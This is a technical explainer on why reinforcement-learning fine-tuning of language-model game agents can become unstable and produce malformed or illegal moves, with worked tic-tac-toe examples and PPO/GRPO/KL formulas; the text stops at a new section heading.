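# Stability of reinforcement learning fine-tuning for language model agents that must follow game rules

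## How a language model is trained to play a game under rules

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning further trains a language model that can already write fluent text, using the results of the model's own behaviour. The model acts, a program scores what happened, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. Developers use the method to build agents, which are systems in which the model's text carries out actions, such as moving a chess piece, clicking a button in a web shop or opening a drawer in a simulated kitchen. Games suit the method well because a short program can apply the rules and work out the result, so nobody has to grade answers by hand.

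Games also place stricter requirements on a model's output than prose, where quality can vary by degree. In chess, a program must be able to read the model's text as a move, and that move is either legal or illegal. Training often goes well for a while before the model starts to produce unreadable or illegal moves. In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the training of such agents highly unstable and prone to collapse, meaning a lasting fall in performance during training, often with exploding gradients or a loss of variety in the outputs. However, the chess model in *The Weight of Silence* (2026) played more legal moves after reinforcement learning than before it.

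### One turn, from board to reward

A prompt in *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains this tic-tac-toe position, with O to move and digits for the empty squares:

```
O | O | X
4 | X | 6
7 | 8 | 9
```

X holds squares 3 and 5 and threatens to finish the diagonal at 7. O has to play there.

At the start of the turn, a program that holds the true state of the game prints it as text. Here the text gives the rules, the board, the player to move and the free squares, which are 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The list of free squares is a simple action mask, which is a list or filter that marks the actions the current state allows. Without a mask, the model has to work out the legal moves from the board.

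The model then writes its output token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For any given prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. This distribution is called the policy, and it is what training changes. Most set-ups require some reasoning inside one pair of tags and an action inside another. The tic-tac-toe prompt uses labelled fields instead, one for the thought and one for the move, a digit from 1 to 9. Nearly all of the output is reasoning. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe and two other games by having each model play against itself, and reports average reasoning of about 1,600 to 4,100 tokens per step at the checkpoints it lists.

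Next, a small piece of code called a parser extracts the action, 7, from the model's output and discards the rest. The game confirms that square 7 is free, puts an O there, takes the opponent's reply and prints the new board. In Liu and colleagues' games, the model receives no reward until the end, when it gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. A rollout is one such episode, or part of one, sampled from the current policy and used for training.

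The same loop runs in the environments used in most of the relevant experiments. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid of ice with holes in it, and a step may slide in the wrong direction. ALFWorld is a simulated household described in text, where the agent does tasks such as heating food and putting it on a table. WebShop is a mock online store where the agent searches for and buys an item that fits a written request. In chess, the model must give its move in a fixed notation, such as the start and end squares.

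### Breaking the rules and merely losing

If the model fills the move field with the words "bottom corner", a parser that expects a digit finds no action, and the output is malformed. If the model writes 5 instead, the parser finds an action, but the move is illegal because X already occupies that square. Rule violations consist of malformed outputs and illegal moves.

The answer 8 is legal, but it loses to an opponent who sees the diagonal, because X replies at 7. The same is true of 4, 6 and 9, which leaves only one of the five legal moves that doesn't lose this way. A player could therefore keep losing without ever breaking a rule.

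In *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, Gumaan (2026) identifies losing moves by exact computation, so no human or machine has to judge them. In Connect Four, a legal move counts as losing if it gives the opponent an immediate winning reply, which a program can check by trying every reply. In Sokoban, a push counts as losing if an exhaustive search could solve the room before the push but not after it.

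Studies draw the line between malformed and illegal moves in different places. If the model answers 12 and the board has no such square, the parser can still read the number, so the move is illegal by the definitions above. Gumaan likewise counts a non-existent column as illegal. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions* (2024) puts a wrong format, a number out of range and an occupied square into one class of invalid moves. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) counts an action as invalid if it fails parsing or a check against the list of permitted action forms, but these tests show little about whether the current state allows the action. Old text-adventure parsers were often more precise. According to *TALES* (2025), their error messages typically show whether the program could not parse a command or parsed it but could not carry it out.

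These differences affect what a reported number means. An early checkpoint in *The Weight of Silence*, trained only by imitation, used the right format in all 100 test positions, but it chose a legal move in only 38% of them and the move preferred by Stockfish, a strong chess engine, in 9%. Reporting only the format score would have made the model seem to follow the rules perfectly. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (2026) also separates these skills in training. It uses one objective for predicting a legal move and another for predicting the best move, and it gives equal weight to the rewards for legality and format.

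### What the game does after a violation

Suppose O answers 5, the occupied square. The program's designers have four main ways to handle such an illegal move, and they often combine them.

The game environment can ignore an illegal move and leave the board unchanged. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a training system for agents that act over many turns. In its version of Sokoban, the agent gets a warning for an invalid action but no message for a blocked move. An ignored violation can still hurt the agent's chances, because RAGEN's test episodes stop after five turns and a wasted turn leaves one fewer for solving the puzzle.

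Training can penalize badly formatted responses and illegal moves, though choosing the size of the penalty is a separate problem. RAGEN subtracts 0.1 for a badly formatted response. In ARLArena, Wang and colleagues subtract a fixed amount from the final reward when tags are missing or wrongly nested, or when stray text appears outside them. In chess, *Mixture of Masters* (2026) gives −1 for malformed notation, between −1 and 0 for a readable but illegal move depending on how close it comes to a legal one, and 1 for any legal move, good or bad.

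The game program can allow a retry after an illegal move. In *Grid-Based Game Competitions* (title shortened), the program reported why the move was invalid and prompted the player again, and it disqualified a player after more than three invalid moves in tic-tac-toe, six in Connect Four or fifteen in Gomoku. Gumaan tested eight small models, none above 1.7 billion parameters, and found that a transcript containing the rejected move and the error message made the same illegal move more likely on average. The effect was clear in four of the eight models and reversed in one. It also depended on how plausible the move had been. Moves that the model would hardly have played became more likely, and moves that it was about to play became less likely, though the models still repeated 38% of those when they always chose the most probable token. The models had no reinforcement learning on the games,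 so a rollout with retries may contain repeated violations that the training did not cause.

A player that breaks a rule can also forfeit the turn or the game. In the chess training of *VAM* (2026), a missing tag, a malformed move or an illegal move earns a fixed negative reward and ends the rollout. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition of 944 agents in four text games. In its sample from the word game Codenames, a team loses its turn after an invalid guess. In2AI, the team that won the competition's general track, ended a training episode at the first violation, recorded the type of violation and the player responsible, and then penalised the offending step.

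In the tic-tac-toe position, if the illegal move 5 forfeits the game and a loss gives a reward of −1, then 5 receives the same reward as the legal blunder 8.

### How the update works

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that the expected reward goes up. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, give the basic rule:

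$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta), \qquad \nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,A_t\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $J(\theta)$ for the expected total reward of an episode. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space in which a quantity rises fastest, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves in that direction. The policy takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$. For a language model, the action is usually one token and the state is all the text before it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over rollouts.

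The remaining factor, $A_t$, is the advantage, which measures how much better a sampled output did than the baseline, the result expected in that situation. If O has averaged −0.4 from positions like this one, a rollout that plays 7 and ends in a draw has an advantage of 0.4, and the update raises the probability of all its tokens, including the reasoning. A rollout that loses has an advantage of −0.6, and the update lowers the probability of its tokens. Zheng and colleagues explain that subtracting a baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. For the baseline, Liu and colleagues keep a separate running average of past results for each game and side, because the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe can expect to do better.

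Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adds a limit on how far the model may move on the strength of one set of rollouts. It compares the probability of each token $y_t$ now with its probability when the model sampled it:

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}, \qquad J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

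In these formulas $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ the output up to that token and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the policy that produced the rollout. The clip function limits the importance ratio $\rho_t$ to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and the minimum selects the smaller of the two products. SPIRAL uses $\varepsilon=0.2$. With this value, if the token 7 had a probability of 0.30 when sampled and a positive advantage, the sample stops contributing to the gradient once updates raise that probability above 0.36. A token that began at 0.10 with a negative advantage stops contributing below 0.08. Clipping does not pull a probability back, and updates on other samples can still move it further because every output depends on the same parameters. Several later methods soften this cut-off or apply it to whole outputs.

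PPO usually gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the reward still to come. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without one. It samples $G$ outputs for the same prompt and compares them with each other:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

$R_i$ is the total reward of output $i$, $\bar R$ is the mean reward of the $G$ outputs, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation (std) of their rewards, a measure of spread. Every token of the output receives the same $\hat A_i$, which replaces $A_t$ in the clipped objective. For example, of four rollouts from the tic-tac-toe position, one might play 7 and draw, for a reward of 0, while the others play 8 (a blunder), play the illegal 5, and write no digit. Under forfeiture, each of those three gets −1. The mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the draw has an advantage of 1.73, while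 the blunder, the illegal move and the malformed output all have the same advantage, −0.58. If all four had scored −1, every difference from the mean would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. In RAGEN, Wang and colleagues apply the formula to entire episodes, 16 from each starting state.

Many set-ups add a tether. A frozen copy of the model, usually from before reinforcement learning, serves as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a KL penalty makes it costly to move away from it:

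$$r_{\text{total}}=r-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward from the game and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. The penalty discourages policy drift, which is movement away from the starting behaviour that the task reward does not require. In ARLArena, Wang and colleagues add the penalty to the training loss instead of the reward and estimate it for each token as $\delta-1-\log\delta$, where $\delta$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the policy gives a token 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the estimate is 0.19. SPIRAL and the winning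 In2AI entry in *MINDGAMES* set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the penalty.

### Batches, minibatches and update epochs

A batch is the set of rollouts the model plays before training on any of them. RAGEN uses a batch of 128 rollouts, 16 from each of 8 starting states. The training program can split the batch into minibatches and take one gradient step on each. One full pass over the batch is an update epoch. Liu and colleagues use a batch of 128, two update epochs and a learning rate of one millionth, over 400 training steps.

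A batch of 128, minibatches of 32 and two update epochs would give eight gradient steps. At the first step, the policy is still the one that played the games, so every importance ratio is 1. By the eighth, the parameters have changed seven times, but the rollouts still come from the policy from before the first step. This gap between the policy that produced the data and the policy being updated is called staleness, and it grows with the learning rate, the number of minibatches and the number of epochs.

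### Measuring stability

Stability is easier to pin down as a set of curves than as a single property.

| Measure | What it is | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Malformed outputs and illegal moves as a share of all outputs | A rise |
| Valid-format ratio | Share of outputs that the parser can read | A fall |
| Success rate | Share of episodes that end in a win or a solved task | A lasting fall |
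| Gradient norm | Size of the gradient, hence how hard a batch pushes on the parameters | Spikes, or a slide to almost nothing |
| Entropy | How widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens | A sudden drop or erratic jumps |
| Divergence from the sampling policy | KL between the current policy and the one that played the rollouts | A jump |
| Divergence from the reference model | KL between the current policy and the frozen copy | Fast growth without better play |

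These curves often go wrong together. When Wang and colleagues trained agents on ALFWorld in ARLArena with two methods that clip loosely, both runs broke down near step 130. Gradient norm and divergence exploded, the valid-format ratio dropped sharply, and the success rate collapsed. Some measures change earlier than others. In one of the RAGEN runs on Frozen Lake, Wang and colleagues saw the spread of rewards across rollouts shrink at step 40, while the average reward held up until step 90. In a *ChessArena* (2025) run that rewarded only the engine's top move, entropy dropped steeply and then spiked erratically as the run collapsed. These step counts do not transfer to other models or games, and a shrinking spread can also mean that the policy has learned the task.

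The valid-format ratio covers only one of the two kinds of violation, since it reflects malformed outputs but not illegal moves. The ARLArena curves therefore show agents losing the required format, but not how often the environment would refuse a readable action.

Average reward, which most people look at first, can rise while the model breaks the rules more often. Suppose a win earns 1, any other result earns 0, each violation subtracts 0.1, and the model can retry after a violation. A model that wins half its games with 0.2 violations per game averages 0.48. If it later wins 60% of its games with one violation per game, it averages 0.50, despite breaking the rules five times as often.

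Average reward is even less informative in self-play. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the average over both sides is zero throughout training, whether the games are played well or end in forfeits. Liu and colleagues also measured win rates against a fixed outside opponent, which avoids this problem. But an outside opponent can make mistakes too. In *MINDGAMES*, a small group of models made so many errors in the social deduction game Secret Mafia that the rankings partly rewarded agents for surviving other players' failures. In training chat assistants rather than game players, Zheng and colleagues found that response length, divergence from the starting model and perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token) were better indicators of stability than reward.

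A reward based only on the final state can miss rule violations. In *MindTopo*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) had video generators produce solutions to three puzzles and checked 1,890 of the videos frame by frame. For a given generator and puzzle, up to 35.2% of the videos ended in a solved position, but none reached it by legal steps alone. The generators drew the boards themselves, so no game program could reject an illegal move. In Sokoban or chess, the program rejects illegal moves, so an agent cannot use them to win. It can still attempt many of them before winning, though, and a reward for winning alone will not reflect those attempts.

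## How a policy-gradient update can make an illegal move more likely

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so an update that lowers one must raise others. If the update lowers the probability of a token for a legal but losing move, some of that probability can go to illegal moves, even though no reward favoured them.

The model computes these probabilities in two stages. It gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

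$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \frac{\partial \log \pi_a}{\partial z_i}=\mathbf 1[i=a]-\pi_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$, and $\mathbf 1[i=a]$ equals 1 for the sampled option $a$ and 0 for all the others. The second formula gives the direction in which each logit must move to make the sampled option more probable. Combined with the policy-gradient rule, it gives the change in every logit after one sample with advantage $A$ and learning rate $\alpha$:

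$$\Delta z_i=\alpha A\,(\mathbf 1[i=a]-\pi_i)$$

A positive advantage raises the sampled option's logit and lowers all the others, and a negative advantage does the reverse. The formula has no term for the rules of the game, so it raises the logits of illegal moves in the same way as those of legal moves.

### One punished move

In tic-tac-toe the move is a single digit, so the calculation applies to that one token. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to three legal moves and 0.1 to an illegal move. It plays the first move and loses, so $A=-1$. With a step size of 1, chosen to make the changes easy to see, the first move's logit falls by 0.5 and the others rise by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The illegal move's probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.119. The table shows two other cases with the same starting probabilities.

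| Move | Before | First move punished | First move rewarded | Third move punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, legal | 0.500 | 0.326 | 0.672 | 0.597 |
| Second, legal | 0.300 | 0.436 | 0.181 | 0.293 |
| Third, legal | 0.100 | 0.119 | 0.074 | 0.029 |
| Fourth, illegal | 0.100 | 0.119 | 0.074 | 0.080 |

Punishing the first move lowers its probability by 0.174, and 0.136 of that goes to the second move. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, punishing a sampled option raises the logit of every unsampled option in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely option gains most unless it is the one being punished.

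The last column shows that a higher logit does not guarantee a higher probability. Punishing the unlikely third move raises the illegal move's logit by 0.1, but it raises the first move's logit by 0.5, so the illegal move's probability falls to 0.080. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. For a small step, punishing move $a$ makes an unsampled move $i$ more probable exactly when $\pi_i+\pi_a>\sum_j \pi_j^2$. The right-hand side is never larger than the highest probability, so punishing the model's most probable move makes every other move, including illegal ones, at least slightly more probable. Punishing a move the model hardly ever plays mostly raises the probability of its most probable move. *SPS* (2026) extends the squeezing argument from single tokens to whole outputs.

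Whether this redistribution harms rule-following depends on what the model would have played instead. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive much the same token-level formula and regard the redistribution as an advantage, because probability moves to alternatives the model already finds plausible. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only by penalizing its wrong answers. Its accuracy on the MATH test set rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, against 76.3% for full GRPO, and its outputs stayed more varied. This is good evidence that punishment is not harmful in itself, but the study measured correct answers, not how often answers were malformed, and it used a model with strong prior knowledge of the subject. In a model that often chooses illegal moves, like the early chess checkpoint in *The Weight of Silence*, the most plausible alternative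 to a losing move may well be illegal.

Malformed outputs raise a slightly different problem, because a position has few good moves and the vocabulary has very many tokens. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* that negative updates spread to many irrelevant tokens and so cause instability. By the formula above, the logit of each irrelevant token rises only minutely. If 100,000 irrelevant tokens share a probability of 0.01, the average one has a probability of one ten-millionth, and its logit rises by about that much. Their combined probability can still grow, because the probability that the punished token loses is redistributed among the other tokens. With one token at 0.9, another at 0.09 and the rest sharing 0.01, punishing the first with a step size of 1 raises the combined probability of the rest to about 0.0108.

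Gao and colleagues also tested the claim, using a method that shrinks a token's update as its importance ratio moves away from 1. In maths training, a 30-billion-parameter model was most stable when negative updates shrank slightly faster than positive ones, and least stable when they shrank slightly more slowly. The method doesn't change updates at a ratio of 1, so the result concerns stale samples. Gao and colleagues judged stability by reward and accuracy, so their results don't establish whether the unstable runs produced more malformed text.

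### What happens on average

A single punished loss raises the illegal move's logit, but training also includes wins, which lower it, and violations, which lower it a lot. With exact advantages, the sum of these effects is simple:

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[\Delta z_i]=\alpha\Big(\pi_iA_i-\pi_i\sum_a \pi_aA_a\Big)=\alpha\,\pi_iA_i$$

The sum over $a$ is zero because exact advantages average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) prove this identity in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. An illegal move's logit therefore rises on average only if the move does better than the policy's average, for instance because the rewards favor breaking the rules.

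In the four-move example, suppose the first move and the illegal move each earn −1 and the other two earn 0. The policy's average reward is −0.6, so the advantages are −0.4 for the first and illegal moves and 0.6 for the other two. The model samples the first move half the time, which raises the illegal move's logit by 0.04. Sampling either of the other two lowers it by 0.06. The model samples the illegal move one time in ten, which lowers its logit by 0.36. On average, the illegal move's logit changes by −0.04, which equals $\pi_iA_i$.

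This result applies to logits, and probabilities can behave differently. The first move's logit falls by an average of 0.2, five times as far as the illegal move's, because the model plays it five times as often. After one average step of size 1, the illegal move's probability barely changes, from 0.100 to 0.099. As the model plays this losing move less, its average result improves, and the illegal move's advantage becomes more negative (about −0.48 after that step). If a violation is penalized no more than a legal loss, the model may therefore keep committing it for some time while it learns to avoid common blunders.

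### Few samples and imperfect baselines

Real training estimates the average from a small number of samples. If a violation has a probability of 0.01 per output, about 85% of groups of 16 outputs don't contain it, and those groups give no direct signal against it.

GRPO partly guards against this because the advantages in a group sum to zero. If all 16 outputs sample a move from exactly the same distribution, their effects on an unsampled move's logit cancel at the first gradient step. Reasoning weakens this safeguard because each output samples its move after a different chain of thought, and so in a different context. In a losing output's context, the negative advantage raises the logits of illegal moves, and the winning outputs offset this only to the extent that their updates carry over to that context.

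When a rare violation does appear, the correction can be large. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that a single success in a group of 16 has an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. By symmetry, a single failure among 15 successes has an advantage of −3.87. PPO's clipping doesn't reduce this number because it limits only the importance ratio. The illegal move's logit may then rise slowly over several batches and drop sharply in the next. This process tends to limit itself, because a violation that becomes more common also appears in more groups and is penalized more often. Sampling noise alone should therefore make the violation rate fluctuate more than rise. The limit is probably weaker for malformed outputs, which can take many forms, each too rare for training to penalize often.

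A baseline that is too high by the same amount for every action leaves the expected update unchanged, but it changes individual updates. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) found that baselines that produce equally noisy gradients still lead to different learning. A low baseline makes an agent repeat whatever it has just tried, and a high one pushes it away from its recent choices. The application to games is an inference, but in self-play a running average of past results may lag behind an improving opponent and so be too high. Training would then lower the probability of most legal moves the model plays, and each of these updates would raise the logits of moves it did not play, including illegal ones.

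GRPO's group baseline also introduces errors. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that including an output's own reward in the group mean scales down the expected advantage without changing its sign, whereas dividing by the standard deviation adds a bias that depends on the policy. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) considers only groups with mixed results, since the others give no update. In those groups, a wrong answer to an easy prompt receives a negative advantage that is too small in magnitude before any rescaling. For example, if the model succeeds 95% of the time and each group has four outputs, the mean reward in mixed groups is about 0.73 instead of 0.95. The update would therefore still push against a violation in an easy position, but less strongly than it should.

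Errors in a learned critic could reverse the direction of the update. PPO often estimates the advantage partly from the critic's value for the next state. If the game ignores an illegal move and the critic overrates the position that follows, the move's estimated advantage can be positive when its true advantage is negative. The average result does not rule this out, because it assumes correct advantages.

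### Updates that spread to other outputs and positions

So far each choice has had its own adjustable logits. In a language model, the same parameters produce every logit in every position, so an update meant for one output also changes others.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured this on maths questions. For each question, they reset the model, made one GRPO update from eight outputs, and recorded how much the log-probability of the correct outputs changed. For many questions it barely rose, and for some it fell. When they removed the negative advantages, many of the gains became several times larger. In their theory, the interference comes from punished tokens whose internal representations resemble those of the correct output.

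One of the punished outputs that Deng and colleagues examined had the right answer in the wrong format. An update against a malformed output can also hold down the probability of a well-formed output that shares most of its text. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a similar conflict in search agents, where two rollouts with almost identical plans and queries receive opposite updates because only one ends in the right answer. But dropping every negative update lowered average performance by 1.3% compared with ordinary GRPO in Deng and colleagues' tests.

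Zabounidis and colleagues' main theorem describes a form of interference between positions that they call valid action suppression. When an agent repeatedly tries an action in states where it is invalid, training lowers the action's probability. Some of that decrease carries over to a state the agent has not reached yet, where the action is valid and perhaps necessary. In their example, an agent in a corridor learns not to use "descend", which also makes it less likely to use the action at the staircase it has yet to reach.

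The proof assumes that the logit of action $a$ in state $s$ is $\phi(s)^\top w_a$. The vector $\phi(s)$ holds the features the network computes from the state, and $w_a$ is a set of weights belonging to that action. All $n$ actions start out equally likely. The theorem has two conditions:

1. The action is invalid in every visited state and has a negative advantage there.
2. The features of the unvisited state $s^*$ point broadly the same way as the average features of the visited states, weighted by how strongly training punishes the action in each.

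The first condition in the list above corrects the one given by Zabounidis and colleagues, who require only that an invalid action be worse than the best valid one. Their condition does not guarantee that the invalid action's advantage is negative. If an agent mostly plays blunders, an illegal action that the game ignores can be better than the agent's average choice and still worse than its best one. The proof works if the invalid action must be worse than the policy's average.

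Each punishment then moves $w_a$ against the features of a visited state, and the logit at $s^*$ falls because its features are similar. The changes in all $n$ logits sum to zero, which keeps the softmax denominator from shrinking below its starting value. After $T$ updates, this gives

$$\pi_T(a\mid s^*)\le\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},\qquad K_T=\sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1}\alpha\,\phi(s^*)^\top\,\mathbb E_s\big[\pi_\tau(a\mid s)\,|A_\tau(s,a)|\,\phi(s)\big]$$

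The bound is exponential in the accumulated suppression $K_T$, not in the number of updates. Each term of $K_T$ contains the action's current probability in the visited states, so suppression slows as the action becomes rare.

Developers often add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy spread out. According to Zabounidis and colleagues, a bonus of strength $\beta$ keeps the suppressed probability from falling below $\exp(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma)))$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\gamma$ is the factor that discounts later rewards. With $r_{\max}=1$, $\beta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this floor is only $e^{-10{,}000}$. The argument also assumes that the bonus applies at $s^*$, but training computes it only in states the agent visits.

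A stronger entropy bonus can also make illegal moves more likely, because it raises the probability of neglected moves whether or not they are legal. Peng and colleagues built a toy problem with three consecutive choices, four options at each, and six rewarded sequences out of 64. GRPO converged on a single rewarded sequence. With an entropy bonus it found all six, but its accuracy was only 48% because the bonus had also raised the probability of options that led to no reward.

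Zabounidis and colleagues tested their theory on Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, and on a set of corridors with 11 actions in the dungeon game MiniHack. The agents were neural networks trained from scratch, not language models. In Craftax, the probability of choosing "descend" on a staircase fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for over 100 million. In MiniHack, the probability that an agent next to a closed door would open it fell from about 0.09 to below 0.001. Both actions stayed probable when the agents had an action mask, which sets the gradient on invalid actions' logits to zero, according to *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020). The unmasked agents eventually recovered much of the lost performance. In Craftax, the best-performing type of network had a final return of 43.9 without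 a mask and 45.6 with one.

The evidence for the second condition is less direct. Zabounidis and colleagues measured the correlation between the network's features in states where an action was valid and in states where it was not. The correlation stayed between about 0.8 and 1.0 in masked agents but fell to about 0.3 for "descend" in unmasked ones, so the highest correlations come from agents in which the mask had switched suppression off. The researchers attribute the drop in unmasked agents to the collapse of the action's probability. Training the network to also predict which actions were valid lowered the correlation in masked agents to about 0.4. The correlation is also only a proxy for the weighted sum in the theorem.

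A language model's last layer has the same linear form, with one set of weights per token, but the theorem assumes fixed features and equal starting probabilities. Fine-tuning changes the features, and a language model does not start with equal probabilities. The mechanism could still plausibly carry over to chess, where castling is legal in few positions and a model punished for illegal castling might stop castling altogether. The model would then be too cautious, and its violation rate might fall. The theorem shows that punishing invalid actions can make them less likely in states where they are valid, but it does not show that illegal moves become more likely.

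The reverse case, which would produce illegal moves, is an inference that Zabounidis and colleagues neither prove nor test. If a move earns a positive advantage in the visited states, then by the same algebra the update raises its logit in states with similar features, including any where the move is illegal. Ren and Sutherland give a related example from image recognition, where training a network to label one picture as a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for similar-looking pictures of other digits. In the tic-tac-toe position discussed earlier, O avoids losing by playing square 7. A board on which X already holds 7 differs from that position by only a few tokens, so rewarding 7 on the first board could raise its probability on the second, where it is illegal.

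If play often reaches the second board, the model will sometimes try 7 there and training will penalize it. The risk is greater in positions that rollouts seldom reach. If this mechanism causes the illegal moves, they should mostly be moves that training recently rewarded in similar positions, which researchers could check in the logs of a training run. They cannot test this with Zabounidis and colleagues' figures. Unmasked Craftax agents in that study chose valid actions in fewer than 15% of early steps, but only 12–19% of actions are valid in a typical state, so choosing at random would give about the same rate.

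### A group in which every output breaks the rules

GRPO also gets no gradient from the reward when all the outputs for a prompt are violations with the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. This happens where the model is worst at following the rules, and changing the penalty for a violation from −1 to −100 doesn't help. Only a KL penalty or another added term can still change the policy.

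If the model breaks the rules 90% of the time in some position, about 19% of groups of 16 contain only violations. At 99%, the share is about 85%, so the training signal weakens as violations become more common. A baseline from outside the group, such as a running average of past results, prevents this weakening as long as the violations score below it.

This result holds only when the rewards are identical. *EFRame* (2025) points out that when all the answers in a group are equally right or wrong, small additional rewards for length or format determine the advantage, so a wrong answer can get a positive advantage just for being shorter. Graded penalties have a similar effect. Suppose three outputs are malformed and score −1, while the fourth is an illegal move close to a legal one and scores −0.2. The mean is −0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the illegal move has an advantage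 of about 1.73. The update makes that move more likely, which is progress for a model that previously could not write a readable move.

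## Learning rate, repeated passes over a batch, and stale data

The four-move example used one update on one output. Real training usually makes several updates on each batch, so the policy can change a lot before the model plays again.

### How far one batch moves the policy

In the example, the model gives its first move a probability of 0.5, plays it and loses. One step of size 1 lowers that probability to 0.326, an importance ratio of about 0.65. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, clipping removes the gradient from a punished move once its ratio falls below 0.8, which is a probability of 0.4 here. It could not prevent the first step from overshooting this limit, because every ratio is exactly 1 before that step. Clipping does block a second step on the same sample, which would otherwise lower the probability to about 0.20, but it does not undo the first.

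With smaller steps, the probability ends up closer to the clipping limit. When the step size is 0.1, the probability falls gradually, and clipping takes effect after the sixth step.

| Updates on the punished move | Its probability | Importance ratio | Probability of the illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| One step of size 1 | 0.326 | 0.65 | 0.119 |
| Two steps of size 1, without clipping | 0.201 | 0.40 | 0.123 |
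| Six steps of size 0.1 | 0.394 | 0.79 | 0.112 |

The single large step gives the illegal move more probability than the six small ones do. It also does more damage if the loss was bad luck and the first move is usually a good one.

Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, describe the same overshoot and add a second cause, momentum. Most training programs use the Adam optimiser, which bases each step on a running average of recent gradients, so the parameters keep moving for a while after clipping has set a sample's gradient to zero. In one of their tests, many update epochs still improved learning with $\varepsilon$ set to zero, which they attribute to this momentum and to overshooting.

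If training takes $N$ small steps of plain gradient descent on a batch, with learning rate $\alpha$, the policy's parameters move by roughly $N\alpha$ times the average gradient. $N$ is the number of minibatches times the number of update epochs. Doubling the learning rate, doubling the epochs, or halving the minibatch size therefore moves the policy about twice as far on the same rollouts. But a higher learning rate makes each step longer and more likely to overshoot, smaller minibatches make each step noisier, and extra epochs reuse the same samples. Adam complicates this estimate because it rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients.

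Reusing samples delays the correction of rare violations. If a violation has a probability of 0.01 per output, a group of 16 outputs has about a 15% chance of containing one, and training on that group for four epochs doesn't change this. Using four fresh groups instead would raise the chance to 47% but require four times as many rollouts.

Reusing a batch also weakens a safeguard in GRPO. At the first step, the effects of a group's outputs on the logit of an unsampled move can cancel. At later steps, the update multiplies each advantage by the current importance ratio and clipping drops some samples, so the effects no longer cancel.

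Suppose that three of four outputs play the first move and lose, while the fourth plays the second move and draws. After two steps of size 0.2, averaged over the group, the first move's ratio is about 0.86 and the second's is about 1.22. The second move's ratio is now above the upper limit of 1.2, so the draw stops contributing to the gradient, while the three losses still contribute. The third step therefore only penalizes the first move, which raises the illegal move's logit by about 0.008. If the losses had stopped contributing first, the logit would have fallen instead. The effect is small, can raise or lower the logit, and appears only when training takes more than one step on a batch.

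### Learning rates tried on language models

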